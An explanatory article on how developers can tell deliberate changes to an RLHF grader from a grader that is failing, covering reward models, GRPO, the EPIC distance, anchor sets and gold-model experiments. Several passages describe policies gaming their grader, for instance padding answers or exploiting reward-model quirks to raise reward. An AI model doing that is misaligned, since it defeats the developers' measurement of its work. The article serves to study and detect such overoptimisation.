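# Telling deliberate changes to a training reward apart from a grader that is failing

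## How training scores move, and what counts as a degraded grader

In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training a large language model, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a separate component scores each answer, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers track the average score during training and generally want it to rise. Treating a rise as improvement assumes that the scoring component stays fixed, but in many pipelines developers retrain it, rewrite its criteria or move the model to harder tasks during training. The average then moves for reasons that may have little to do with how good the answers are. A scoring component that no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones can produce the same movements.

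### The policy and its graders

The *policy* is the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the situation for a language model as the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The *grader* is whatever assigns the training score.

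A grader can be a *reward model*, a language model whose output layer gives a single number and which is trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. It can also be an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares answers, usually by following written instructions. Those instructions often take the form of a *rubric*, a list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics with different levels of detail, the most detailed being lists of yes-or-no questions.

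Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The predicted probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%, and it is still 73% if they score 102 and 101. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general rule that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because a training pair always contains two answers to the same prompt.

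Two reward models can agree on every comparison and still give average scores of 0.4 and 7, because they share no zero point. Developers can impose one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0. This shift is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't remove offsets that vary between prompts. *Helping or Herding?* adds a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour of the policy it trains, not by its raw scores.

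Rubric scores have a more stable meaning, since "four criteria out of five" means the same thing as long as the five criteria keep their meaning. Rewriting the criteria changes what the score means.

### One round of iterated RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model. In the iterated version developers go round the whole process several times. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, lay out the loop, and one round goes like this:

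1. The latest policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. People mark the better answer of each pair. (Wolf and colleagues simulate the people with a larger reward model.)
3. Developers decide what to do with the pairs from earlier rounds. They can drop them, pool everything, or draw a sample that keeps the dataset the same size.
4. They train a new reward model on the result. It starts from the same checkpoint as its predecessors, with a randomly initialised output layer.
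5. They choose what the policy will actually face: the newest reward model alone, or some combination of all the reward models so far.
6. They optimise the policy for that reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The new policy then writes the answers for the next round.

This process is repeated because optimisation pushes the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, warns that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the new answers. Meta therefore collected preferences in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions.

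Step 4 can make the logged scores jump at the boundary between rounds, even if the policy is the same and the new reward model ranks every answer exactly as the old one did. This can happen because the training objective doesn't tie the new reward model's zero point to the old one's.

### Other places where scores shift on purpose

Some pipelines have no such boundary. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares several schedules at Google DeepMind. The periodic version trains a fresh reward model every 400 batches of 64 prompts. The online version adjusts the existing reward model after every batch. Over 200,000 training prompts, that comes to seven or eight large changes for the periodic version and about 3,100 small ones for the online version. Because the online grader changes gradually, comparing an old version with a new one requires copies saved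 during training. *Cooper* (2025) couples the policy and reward model in a similar way for tasks with reference answers. In each iteration, a rule picks a correct answer from the policy's samples and an assistant model writes a bad counterpart, which gives the reward model new training data.

Rubrics are usually changed for a different reason. As the policy improves, all of its answers come to meet a given criterion, and the criterion no longer distinguishes between them. This is called *saturation*. *RARE* (2026), for instance, tracks when a criterion first gives full credit to all eight sampled answers. Chen and colleagues regard saturation as inevitable for a fixed rubric. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, therefore generates new criteria during training by contrasting the policy's answers with one another. In one demonstration, with a single prompt that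 asked for a survey paper, some answers contained irrelevant computer code, and the evolving rubric gained criteria that penalised it. Such a criterion should lower the scores of the offending answers.

Developers can also change the tasks without changing the grader. *RLVE* (2025) starts with the simplest problems an environment can generate, raises the top difficulty level whenever the policy does well there, and drops the easiest levels once the range grows too wide. *RLAnything* (2026) has a language model rewrite a task when the policy's success rate on it moves outside a set range. It accepts a harder version only if the policy scores lower on it than on the original, but still above a floor.

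All of these are *designed revisions*, changes that developers deliberately make to the grader or the task mix to alter what earns reward or to keep the score informative.

### Three causes of a moved average

The average training score can change because the policy changed, because someone revised the grader or the tasks, or because the grader degraded. *Grader degradation* means that the grader has lost its ability to rank better answers above worse ones among the answers it now has to score.

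In an invented example, a rubric judge scores four answers to a prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.80. The developers revise the rubric, and at the next reading the average is 0.60.

| What happened | Scores, from best answer to worst | Average | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.80 | 6 of 6 |
| The policy now writes worse answers; the new wording made no difference | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.60 | 6 of 6 |
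| Same answers as before; the new rubric is stricter | 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.60 | 6 of 6 |
| Same answers as before; the new rubric confuses the judge | 0.60, 0.55, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 of 6 |

You can't tell these cases apart from the average. Even the full list of scores is identical for the worse policy and the stricter rubric. Running the old rubric on the new answers would separate those two, because it would give 0.60 if the policy got worse and 0.80 if the rubric got stricter. But it would also give 0.80 in the last row, and recognising that case requires knowing which answers are actually better.

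In real cases, these causes mix and can cancel out. If a policy improves while its rubric gets stricter, its average score may stay flat. Degradation can also raise the average. Wolf and colleagues describe policies that reach high scores by exploiting quirks of the reward model without doing what people wanted. Even a frozen reward model can degrade, because the policy can move on to answers that the model ranks inaccurately.

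### Measuring discriminative power

*Discriminative power* is how well a grader separates better answers from worse ones. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the grader puts in the same order as the ground truth. The ground truth is mostly human labels, and labellers disagree, which roughly limits how high the accuracy can go. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a reward model that matches one labeller's choices at that rate does about as well as a second labeller would.

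Accuracy also depends heavily on the pairs tested. On Meta's own test set, the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model ordered 80.7% of pairs correctly where the labeller had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure. If a policy's answers become more alike in quality during training, accuracy on fresh pairs will probably fall even if the grader has not got worse. A fixed set of pairs avoids this problem, but its answers may come to differ from the policy's. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that accuracy on standard benchmarks can mislead when the benchmark answers differ a lot from what the current policy writes.

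Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a grader scores good and bad answers. A grader that puts every good answer 0.001 above every bad one scores 100%. A second measure, the gap between the average score of known good answers and that of known bad ones, captures this distance. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, a difference of 2 within a pair corresponds to a predicted preference of 88% for the higher-scored answer. Comparing raw gaps between graders with different scales means little unless each gap is first divided by that grader's overall spread of scores.

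The share of ties matters most for rubrics. Five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only six different scores, so ties are likely, while a reward model with a continuous output rarely produces an exact tie. Some ties are correct, but finding out which ones requires human labels that also allow ties. Lambert notes that some labelling scales have an even number of steps specifically to rule ties out.

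All of these measures except the raw count of ties need labels or known examples. Score variance within a group of answers to one prompt can be computed without them. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn at random from the policy, so it measures how far apart the grader's scores are for the answers the policy tends to write. It also directly affects whether training can proceed.

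### Why a group without variance teaches nothing

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes an *advantage* for each:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the grader adds the same constant to every score for a prompt, the logged average changes, but the constant cancels out of the advantages. If all the scores in a group are equal, the advantage calculation becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations and sets the advantage to zero in that case, so the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The paper also defines a summary figure, the fraction of prompts whose groups have non-zero variance.

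*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when answers are scored right or wrong, the update from one prompt equals the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G for k correct answers out of G, times a term for the contrast between correct and incorrect answers. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when seven are, and 0 when all eight are. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time on a prompt will get all eight right in about two groups out of three.

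*DAPO* (2025), the report on an open training system led by ByteDance, found that the number of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch affected training. The system therefore kept sampling until the batch held only prompts with mixed results. This filter also changes what a batch average means, because it removes every prompt whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong.

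The variance of a group's scores is not enough to show whether the grader is failing. Zero variance can mean that the answers are equally good or that the grader misses real differences between them, and healthy variance can come from random scores. GRPO amplifies small amounts of noise because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose a slightly noisy judge gives four equally good answers 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.61. Their advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0, 1, 0 and 1.

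Razin and colleagues show that even an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if its rewards vary little across the policy's answers. They prove, for the plain RLHF objective without GRPO's division, that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises this lower bound tenfold, however accurate the reward model is. They also prove that the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. How well a grader separates answers therefore depends on the policy, so a test from an earlier stage of training can go out of date.

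### The diagnostic question

After deliberately revising a grader, developers need to check whether the revision changed the scores as they intended and whether the grader can still rank the current policy's better answers above its worse ones.

A revision to a reward can move scores roughly as its developers intended and still make the grader worse at its job. Suppose developers add a criterion that rewards citing sources, in order to lower the scores of answers that cite none. Those scores fall. But if the grader gives credit for anything that looks like a reference, an answer with invented sources now scores higher than an honest answer without any.

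Developers can check whether scores moved as intended only if they recorded the intention before the change, because afterwards almost any movement can pass for the intended one. Checking whether the grader orders answers correctly requires human labels. A new grader may move all scores together, bunch them closer or swap the order of some answers, and sometimes the swaps are deliberate. If developers wanted to change which answers count as better, the old labels reflect the old standard, and people have to relabel the affected pairs before those pairs can be used to measure the grader's accuracy. Pairs on which both standards agree, such as a correct proof against a wrong one, remain usable as they are.

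## What theory says a comparison of two graders can reveal

Replacing an LLM judge can change scores even on answers that stay the same, which Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) treat as a measurement problem in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Developers who keep the old grader and a sample of the old policy's answers can score both old and new answers with both graders. The four resulting averages split the change in the training log's scores into a part that comes from the grader and a part that comes from the policy.

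### Two graders and two sets of answers

Suppose both policies answer the same prompts and the averages are these:

| | Old policy's answers | New policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| New grader | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The training log contains only two average scores, 0.60 followed by 0.55, a fall of 0.05. Changing the grader while keeping the old answers lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.45, a grader effect of −0.15. Changing the policy as well then adds 0.10. Changing the policy first is equally legitimate. It adds 0.12 under the old grader, and switching to the new grader then subtracts 0.17. Both orders give a total change of −0.05, and in both the policy change raises the score, even though the logged score fell.

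The routes differ by 0.02 because the new grader gives less credit for the policy's change (0.10) than the old grader does (0.12). Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. You could average the two routes and report −0.16 for the grader and +0.11 for the policy, but averaging is a convention, and it hides the interaction. This arithmetic works for any four numbers, regardless of which grader is better.

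An interaction can have different causes. The developers may have wanted to stop rewarding something that the new policy does more often, such as writing at length. The new grader may be worse at recognising the improvement. Or it may just use a narrower scale. Multiplying the old grader's averages by 5/6 and subtracting 0.05 gives exactly the new grader's 0.45 and 0.55, but that fit is no evidence for a narrower scale, since a straight line passes through any two points. Developers need the scores of individual answers to choose between these explanations.

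Small interactions can matter a great deal when the policy's true gain is also small. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case in which a new system's true pass rate is 65%, two percentage points higher than the old system's. Of every hundred outputs that deserve to pass, the judge passes three fewer for the new system than for the old one. The measured change is then −0.25 points. The extra missed passes lower it by 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 points, and the judge's ordinary errors, which shrink any measured gain, account for the rest of the difference. The same judge scores both systems in this example, so a grader that never changed can still treat two kinds of answer unequally. Even the old grader's +0.12 in the table above therefore doesn't prove that the policy improved.

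### Which differences matter to training

The size of the gap between two graders' scores is a poor guide to how differently they would train a policy. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Multiplying a reward by a huge positive number changes its scores greatly but leaves its ranking of policies the same. Two rewards can also be almost equal everywhere and rank policies in opposite orders, if they are the same reward multiplied by a tiny number and by minus that number.

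What counts as a harmless difference depends on how the policy is trained. With no penalty for drifting from its starting point, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so only a change of top answer matters. With such a penalty, scale matters too. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength η:

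probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / η)

If the starting policy writes two answers equally often, their scores are 1 apart, and η = 1, the best penalised policy writes the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If a new grader doubles all the scores, that share rises to 88%, even though the two graders agree on every comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding an offset that depends only on the prompt still leaves the best penalised policy unchanged.

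Adding a constant to every score in a group leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. *ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying every score in a group by one positive number also leaves them unchanged, even if the number differs between groups. Uneven changes do affect the advantages. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SetGRPO* that changing one answer's score alters the group's mean and standard deviation, which shifts the other answers' advantages as well.

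| Change in the new grader | Best policy without a penalty | Best policy with a drift penalty | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a constant to all answers to a prompt | Same | Same | Same |
| Doubles every score | Same | Further from the start | Same |
| Stretches scores unevenly but keeps their order | Same | Different | Usually different |
| Swaps two answers | Different if the top answer changes | Different | Different |

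The third row implies that two graders can rank individual answers identically but rank policies differently, which a check of rank consistency would miss. Suppose the old grader scores three answers 0, 0.6 and 1, and the new one scores them 0, 0.3 and 1. A policy that always writes the middle answer averages 0.6 under the old grader and 0.3 under the new one. A policy that writes the best and worst answers half the time each averages 0.5 under both, so it is worse than the first policy under the old grader and better under the new one. For one-off choices like these, Skalse and colleagues cite the general result that two scoring functions rank all possible mixtures of answers alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A policy free to pick the best answer every time would still choose the same answer under either grader.

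Tasks with many steps, such as operating a web browser, allow another harmless difference, called potential shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two rewards equivalent if

R_B(s, a, s′) = λ·R_A(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step, a is the action, and s′ is the situation after it. λ is a positive scale, γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and Φ assigns a number to each situation. Each step adds the discounted value of Φ at s′ and subtracts the value of Φ at s. Over a long run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only a constant set by the starting situation, so the best policies don't change. A grader that starts giving credit for partial progress in this way will therefore produce very different logs even though the best behaviour is the same.

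### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues turned this notion of equivalence into a distance between two rewards, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. Computing it doesn't require training a policy. It has two steps. The first puts each reward into a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. The added terms estimate the typical reward around s and s′ and remove it, which cancels any potential shaping. The second step converts the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, computed over a chosen sample of steps, into a Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

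For a grader that scores one whole answer to a prompt, the first step amounts to subtracting the average score for that prompt. Suppose two graders score three answers to each of two prompts. The old grader gives 1, 2, 3 for both prompts, and the new grader gives 11, 12, 13 for the first and 1, 2, 3 for the second. The raw scores have a correlation of only 0.16, which gives a distance of 0.65. After subtraction, both graders give −1, 0, 1 for each prompt, and the distance is 0. This is correct because adding 10 points to every answer to the first prompt can't change which answers a policy should prefer.

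Gleave and colleagues prove that replacing a reward with an equivalent one never changes its EPIC distance to any other reward. They also prove that EPIC behaves like an ordinary distance, except that two different rewards can be at distance 0. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. They propose using this to measure rewards against an easily obtained stand-in for the true one, and the same reasoning applies to a revised grader. If the old grader is 0.10 from the true reward and the new one is 0.05 from the old, the new one is at most 0.15 from the true reward. If the revision moved the grader by 0.50 instead, the new one is between 0.40 and 0.60 from the true reward. Comparison with a trusted old grader can therefore support a small revision but gives little support to a large one.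 If the revision changed what counts as a good answer, the old grader's distance was to a true reward that no longer applies.

Their main theorem limits regret, the return that a policy gives up by being optimal for the wrong reward:

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the reward. K depends on how closely the sample matches the behaviour of the two optimal policies. If one of those policies takes some step 20% of the time and the step makes up 1% of the sample, K must be at least 20. If the step never occurs in the sample, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

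Skalse and colleagues argue in *STARC* that this guarantee covers the wrong policies, because it considers only optimal ones and training usually stops before reaching one. They show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on worst-case regret when regret covers any pair of policies. This doesn't contradict Gleave and colleagues, who define regret differently and concede that no distance of this kind can give a lower limit in every environment. The objection matters for graders because developers work with language models in the middle of training, which are not optimal for anything.

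The more practical weakness is that EPIC depends on which inputs someone chooses to sample. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, in a task where a point must be steered around a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward as 0.017 when sampling from a policy that moves at random, and 0.00005 when sampling from an expert. Only a mixture of the two policies visited the remote spot often enough to reveal the difference, giving a distance of 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. Yet on the random sample, Mirage came out closer to the true reward than a reward learned from preferences (0.069), whose policies scored −5.57.

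Sampling very broadly also causes problems, because the canonical form pairs situations at random and so requires rewards for steps that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward wasn't trained on anything like this, so its value there is close to arbitrary. The paper's alternative uses a model of the environment to stay near steps that can occur. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, find that both methods still go wrong when the sample covers few of the possible steps. In a ten-by-ten grid there are at least 10,000 pairings of start and end cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

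The space of possible text is far larger than a grid, so any set of answers that developers score will be a tiny fraction of what a policy could write. A small distance between two graders shows only that they are close on the scored answers.

### Origin, order and resolution

A single distance doesn't tell developers what kind of change they are looking at. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, supply a model that does. They studied what happens when a pipeline replaces its LLM judge with a newer version, and they write a judge's score for an answer x as

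score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

The judge assesses x on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and z(x) is the list of those assessments. The judge weights them by w, adds an offset b and passes the total through an increasing function g to get the final score. Any of z, w, b and g can change while the others stay the same.

In an *origin change*, only b changes, so every answer moves by the same amount before g is applied and the order stays the same. In an *order change*, the relative weights in w change, and some answers change rank. In a *resolution change*, g becomes nearly flat over the range of answers that occur, so their scores bunch together. In theory a nearly flat g still separates any two answers, but a judge that reports whole numbers will round them to the same score.

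Changes in how a grader ranks answers are the hardest to undo. Suppose the old grader computes 2 × accuracy + clarity and the new one computes accuracy + 2 × clarity. An answer with accuracy 3 and clarity 1 falls from 7 to 5, while one with accuracy 1 and clarity 3 rises from 5 to 7. A third answer, with accuracy 2 and clarity 1, falls from 5 to 4. Any table for converting old scores into new ones must therefore be wrong about at least one of the two answers that used to score 5. Zhang and Yang prove that if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, a single increasing function converts every old score. They also prove that if the weights are not such a multiple and the answers vary enough, some pairs must swap order and no such function exists.

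The differences are clear on six anchors that the old grader scored 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Kendall's tau measures rank consistency. It is the number of pairs that both graders order the same way minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 15 here.

| New scores | Average (was 4.5) | Kendall's tau | Tied pairs | Pearson distance from old scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
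| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 (origin) | 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 (order) | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 (resolution) | 5.2 | 0.33, or 0.58 corrected for ties | 10 | 0.42 |

The average changes most in the harmless case and does not change at all when three pairs swap. Kendall's tau detects the swaps, but a common version that corrects for ties gives 0.58 for the collapsed grader and 0.6 for the reordered one. Tau alone therefore does not distinguish these two problems, but the number of ties does.

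If these six were answers to one prompt in a GRPO run, the first revision would have no effect on training and the last would have a large one. Before the last revision, the advantages run in even steps from −1.46 to +1.46. Afterwards, the top answer gets +2.24 and all the others get −0.45, including the one that used to be second best. *ViRA* gives the opposite case, in which an answer that scores below eleven equal ones by any amount, however small, gets −3.32. GRPO's scaling keeps the updates at their normal size, so their size doesn't reveal the loss of resolution.

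Zhang and Yang propose a remedy for each class: recalibrate after an origin change, rescore everything after an order change, and withhold a judge that has lost its resolution. They acknowledge the model's limits. Only the scores can be observed, not the weights or the assessments. Real judges may not combine criteria linearly. The model also assumes that both versions read an answer the same way, which their own examination of the judges' written explanations calls into question.

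A further assumption, which matters more for training, is that in their setting the standard is meant to stay the same while the judge changes, so any reordering beyond chance is unwelcome. When developers revise a rubric, they often change the weights on purpose, in which case a change in order is what they asked for. The model can classify that change, but it can't show whether it was the right one.

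### What fixed anchors can identify

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives the clearest argument for repeatedly scoring a fixed set of answers. Li considers a company that monitors its product with an LLM judge and sees scores drop. The current judge keeps rescoring an anchor set, a collection of human-labelled items fixed before monitoring starts. Because the items and labels stay the same, changes in the product cannot affect the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. So if the average gap moves by more than chance allows, the judge has changed. Li uses this argument to build a sequential test that keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen level.

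A shift in the anchors indicates that the judge has changed, but stable anchors don't prove that it is the same, because the change may be too small to detect or may affect a kind of item that the anchor set barely covers. Li pools all topics and notes that this makes the test less able to detect a judge that has changed only on, say, questions about code.

When developers revise a grader deliberately, the argument is sound but establishes only that the grader changed, which they already know. Successful and botched revisions both move the anchor scores. With the old and new graders frozen, the remaining question is whether the scores moved in the intended directions, and developers can't determine this from the scores alone, without knowing what the revision was meant to change.

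### Writing the prediction down first

The intention has to come from a prediction that developers record before they run the new grader. What follows is reasoning from the arguments above, not a published result. Before the change, developers sort pairs of anchors into groups according to what the revision should do to them:

- pairs that should keep their order, because the revision has nothing to do with how they differ
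- pairs that should swap, because the revision is about exactly that difference
- clear cases that must stay well apart under any sensible standard

In the earlier example, the revision rewards citing sources. Two answers without sources, one accurate and one not, should keep their order. If the old grader slightly preferred an accurate answer without sources to an equally accurate one with sources, the new grader should reverse that order. The clear cases should include a comparison between an honest, accurate answer and one full of invented references, because a grader fooled by invented references could still pass every test in the second group.

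Suppose there are 40 pairs that should hold their order, 10 that should swap and 10 clear cases. If 39 hold, 9 swap and all the clear cases stay apart, the revision did roughly what was intended. If 9 swap but 12 of the 40 swap as well, either the revision changed more than intended or the grader is noisy. Rescoring the anchors with an unchanged grader helps distinguish these explanations, because it measures the noise floor, the number of pairs that flip by chance alone. If none of the 10 swap, the new criterion had no visible effect on the difference those pairs test, even if the average score changed. A grader that ordered pairs at random would swap about half of each group, so five swaps out of ten are not evidence that the revision worked.

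The clear cases need a minimum gap, measured relative to the spread of the grader's scores. This measure fails when a grader gives almost everything the same score because, as Zhang and Yang observe, the spread in the denominator becomes tiny and the ratio unstable. Counting ties as well as measuring the gap covers that case.

The closest published work is *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged and to change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. The paper applies these requirements to one judge and edited texts. The procedure here applies them to two graders and a fixed set of answers.

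A failed prediction may mean that the developers misjudged what their own criterion implies rather than that the grader is at fault, so people have to look at the pair and decide. Changing the prediction after seeing the scores would defeat its purpose. Adjusting the rubric until the grader scores these particular anchors as predicted would also defeat it, because the anchors would then measure how well the developers had fitted the rubric to them. Testing on new pairs, sorted by the same rules, avoids this problem.

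### Two blind spots of fixed anchors

A revision that changes what counts as better leaves the anchors with outdated labels, a problem that Li calls anchor staleness. A grader can then lose measured accuracy by following the revision. If the revised standard reverses 20 out of 100 labelled pairs, a new grader that follows it perfectly scores 80% on the old labels, while one that ignores the revision could score 100%.

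The sorted predictions show where to begin relabelling, and a random check of the remaining pairs would catch unexpected reversals. After relabelling, an accuracy of 85% on the new labels can't be compared with last month's 90% on the old ones. Developers can restore the comparison by also measuring the old grader against the new labels, as long as they treat its result as a measure of how far the standard moved, not of how good the old grader was.

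The other blind spot can occur even if the grader is never revised. Suppose a frozen grader orders 95% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 40% of pairs in which the worse answer contains confident padding. Such pairs make up 5% of the anchors, so the grader's accuracy on the anchors is about 92%. During training, the policy learns to pad its answers because padding raises its reward, and soon 60% of the pairs drawn from its answers are of this kind. The grader's accuracy on those drawn pairs is now 62%, but its accuracy on the anchors stays at 92% however long training continues. The anchors don't reveal the drop because nothing the policy does can change them, which is the same property Li's argument relies on.

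The Mirage reward exploited the same weakness in reward distances. Zhang and Yang warn that an audit applies only to the domain its anchors come from. In their experiments, the anchors overstated one judge's shift and understated another's.

The solution is to keep labelling some of the current policy's answers, which costs money. Comparing the two graders requires fewer labels, because pairs on which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference between their accuracies. People need only label the pairs on which the graders disagree. If the graders disagree on 60 of 500 fresh pairs, and the new one is right on 45 of those and the old one on 15, the new one is more accurate by 30 pairs in 500, or 6 percentage points. Measuring the new grader's overall accuracy also requires labels from the other 440 pairs, because two graders that both favour padded answers can agree and both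 be wrong.

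## Experiments in which the correct score is known

People can label only a small share of the answers a policy writes during training. To measure how a grader's errors develop, some experiments replace human labelers with an automatic source that can label every answer. For open-ended tasks, this source is usually a *gold reward model*, a large reward model whose scores the experimenters treat as correct. It labels the pairs of answers used to train a smaller reward model. The experimenters train a policy on the smaller model's scores, then score the policy's answers with both models. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable results, an answer key serves the same purpose.

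### What gold models and answer keys leave out

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports such a test with a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by the judge that trains it rises from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating falls from 803 to 502. The two ratings come from separate fits, so only their directions are comparable. The paper describes the result as a divergence between the grader and the reference, and does not conclude that people would have found the answers worse.

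That caution is justified because a gold model has flaws of its own. If the learned reward model shares one of them and the policy exploits it, both scores rise and the experiment shows no degradation. If the gold model scores unusual answers too low, its score can fall even though people would see no decline.

One partial check is to use gold models from different families. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) averages two, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. The Qwen-based model favoured answers by Qwen models by only about 0.05 standard deviations compared with the Llama-based one. A separate judge agreed with the averaged gold score on 87% of the pairs it decided. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one model's bias, but models from different families can still share a bias.

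An answer key is more reliable, but it exists only for tasks with checkable results. It also checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets full marks.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues used a gold model to study iterated RLHF on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of chatbot instructions. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models 70 million (160 million in a second set of runs) and their gold model 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they used new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The drift penalty was weak, so the policy could move far from its starting point. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

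They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, the size of one round |
| Reward | Newest reward model; average of all reward models' scores; lowest of their scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Policy at the start of a round | Original fine-tuned model; latest policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final weights |

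They plot results against the *KL divergence* from the original policy, a standard measure of drift. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under the trained policy than under the original, averaged over the trained policy's own answers. At a KL divergence of 200, each token of a 256-token answer (the longest allowed) is on average about 2.2 times as likely as under the original policy.

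In the first round, gold scores collapse and turn negative once the KL divergence passes about 200. By the fourth round, they stay positive at high divergence for all three ways of choosing the data. When the data are pooled and the policy restarts from the original model each round, the gap between learned and gold scores steadily narrows. Most methods gain little after the third round, and all of them still show some overoptimisation (a policy's exploitation of its grader's errors) after the fourth.

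Pooling did best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. But pooling also gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, and earlier work had found that more data alone reduces overoptimisation. The runs that used only the newest data are therefore more informative about whether fresh answers help. In those runs, the first and fourth reward models learned from the same number of instructions and the policy started from the same place, but the collapse did not recur. The main difference was that a more recent policy had written the answers.

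Combining reward models helped less. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights did not clearly improve on using the newest one. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

A low gold score after a revision doesn't prove that the new grader is bad, because the policy may still carry damage from an earlier one. When each round continued from the latest policy, that policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite new reward models. Runs that sampled the data in the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every round. To find out whether the new grader is at fault, developers can train a fresh policy on it or test it on labelled pairs.

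### Comparing whole distributions of scores

A comparison of average scores can miss errors among the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compare the full distribution of learned scores with that of gold scores:

1. Every 300 training steps, the policy answers 2,000 instructions that it has not trained on, and both models score the answers.
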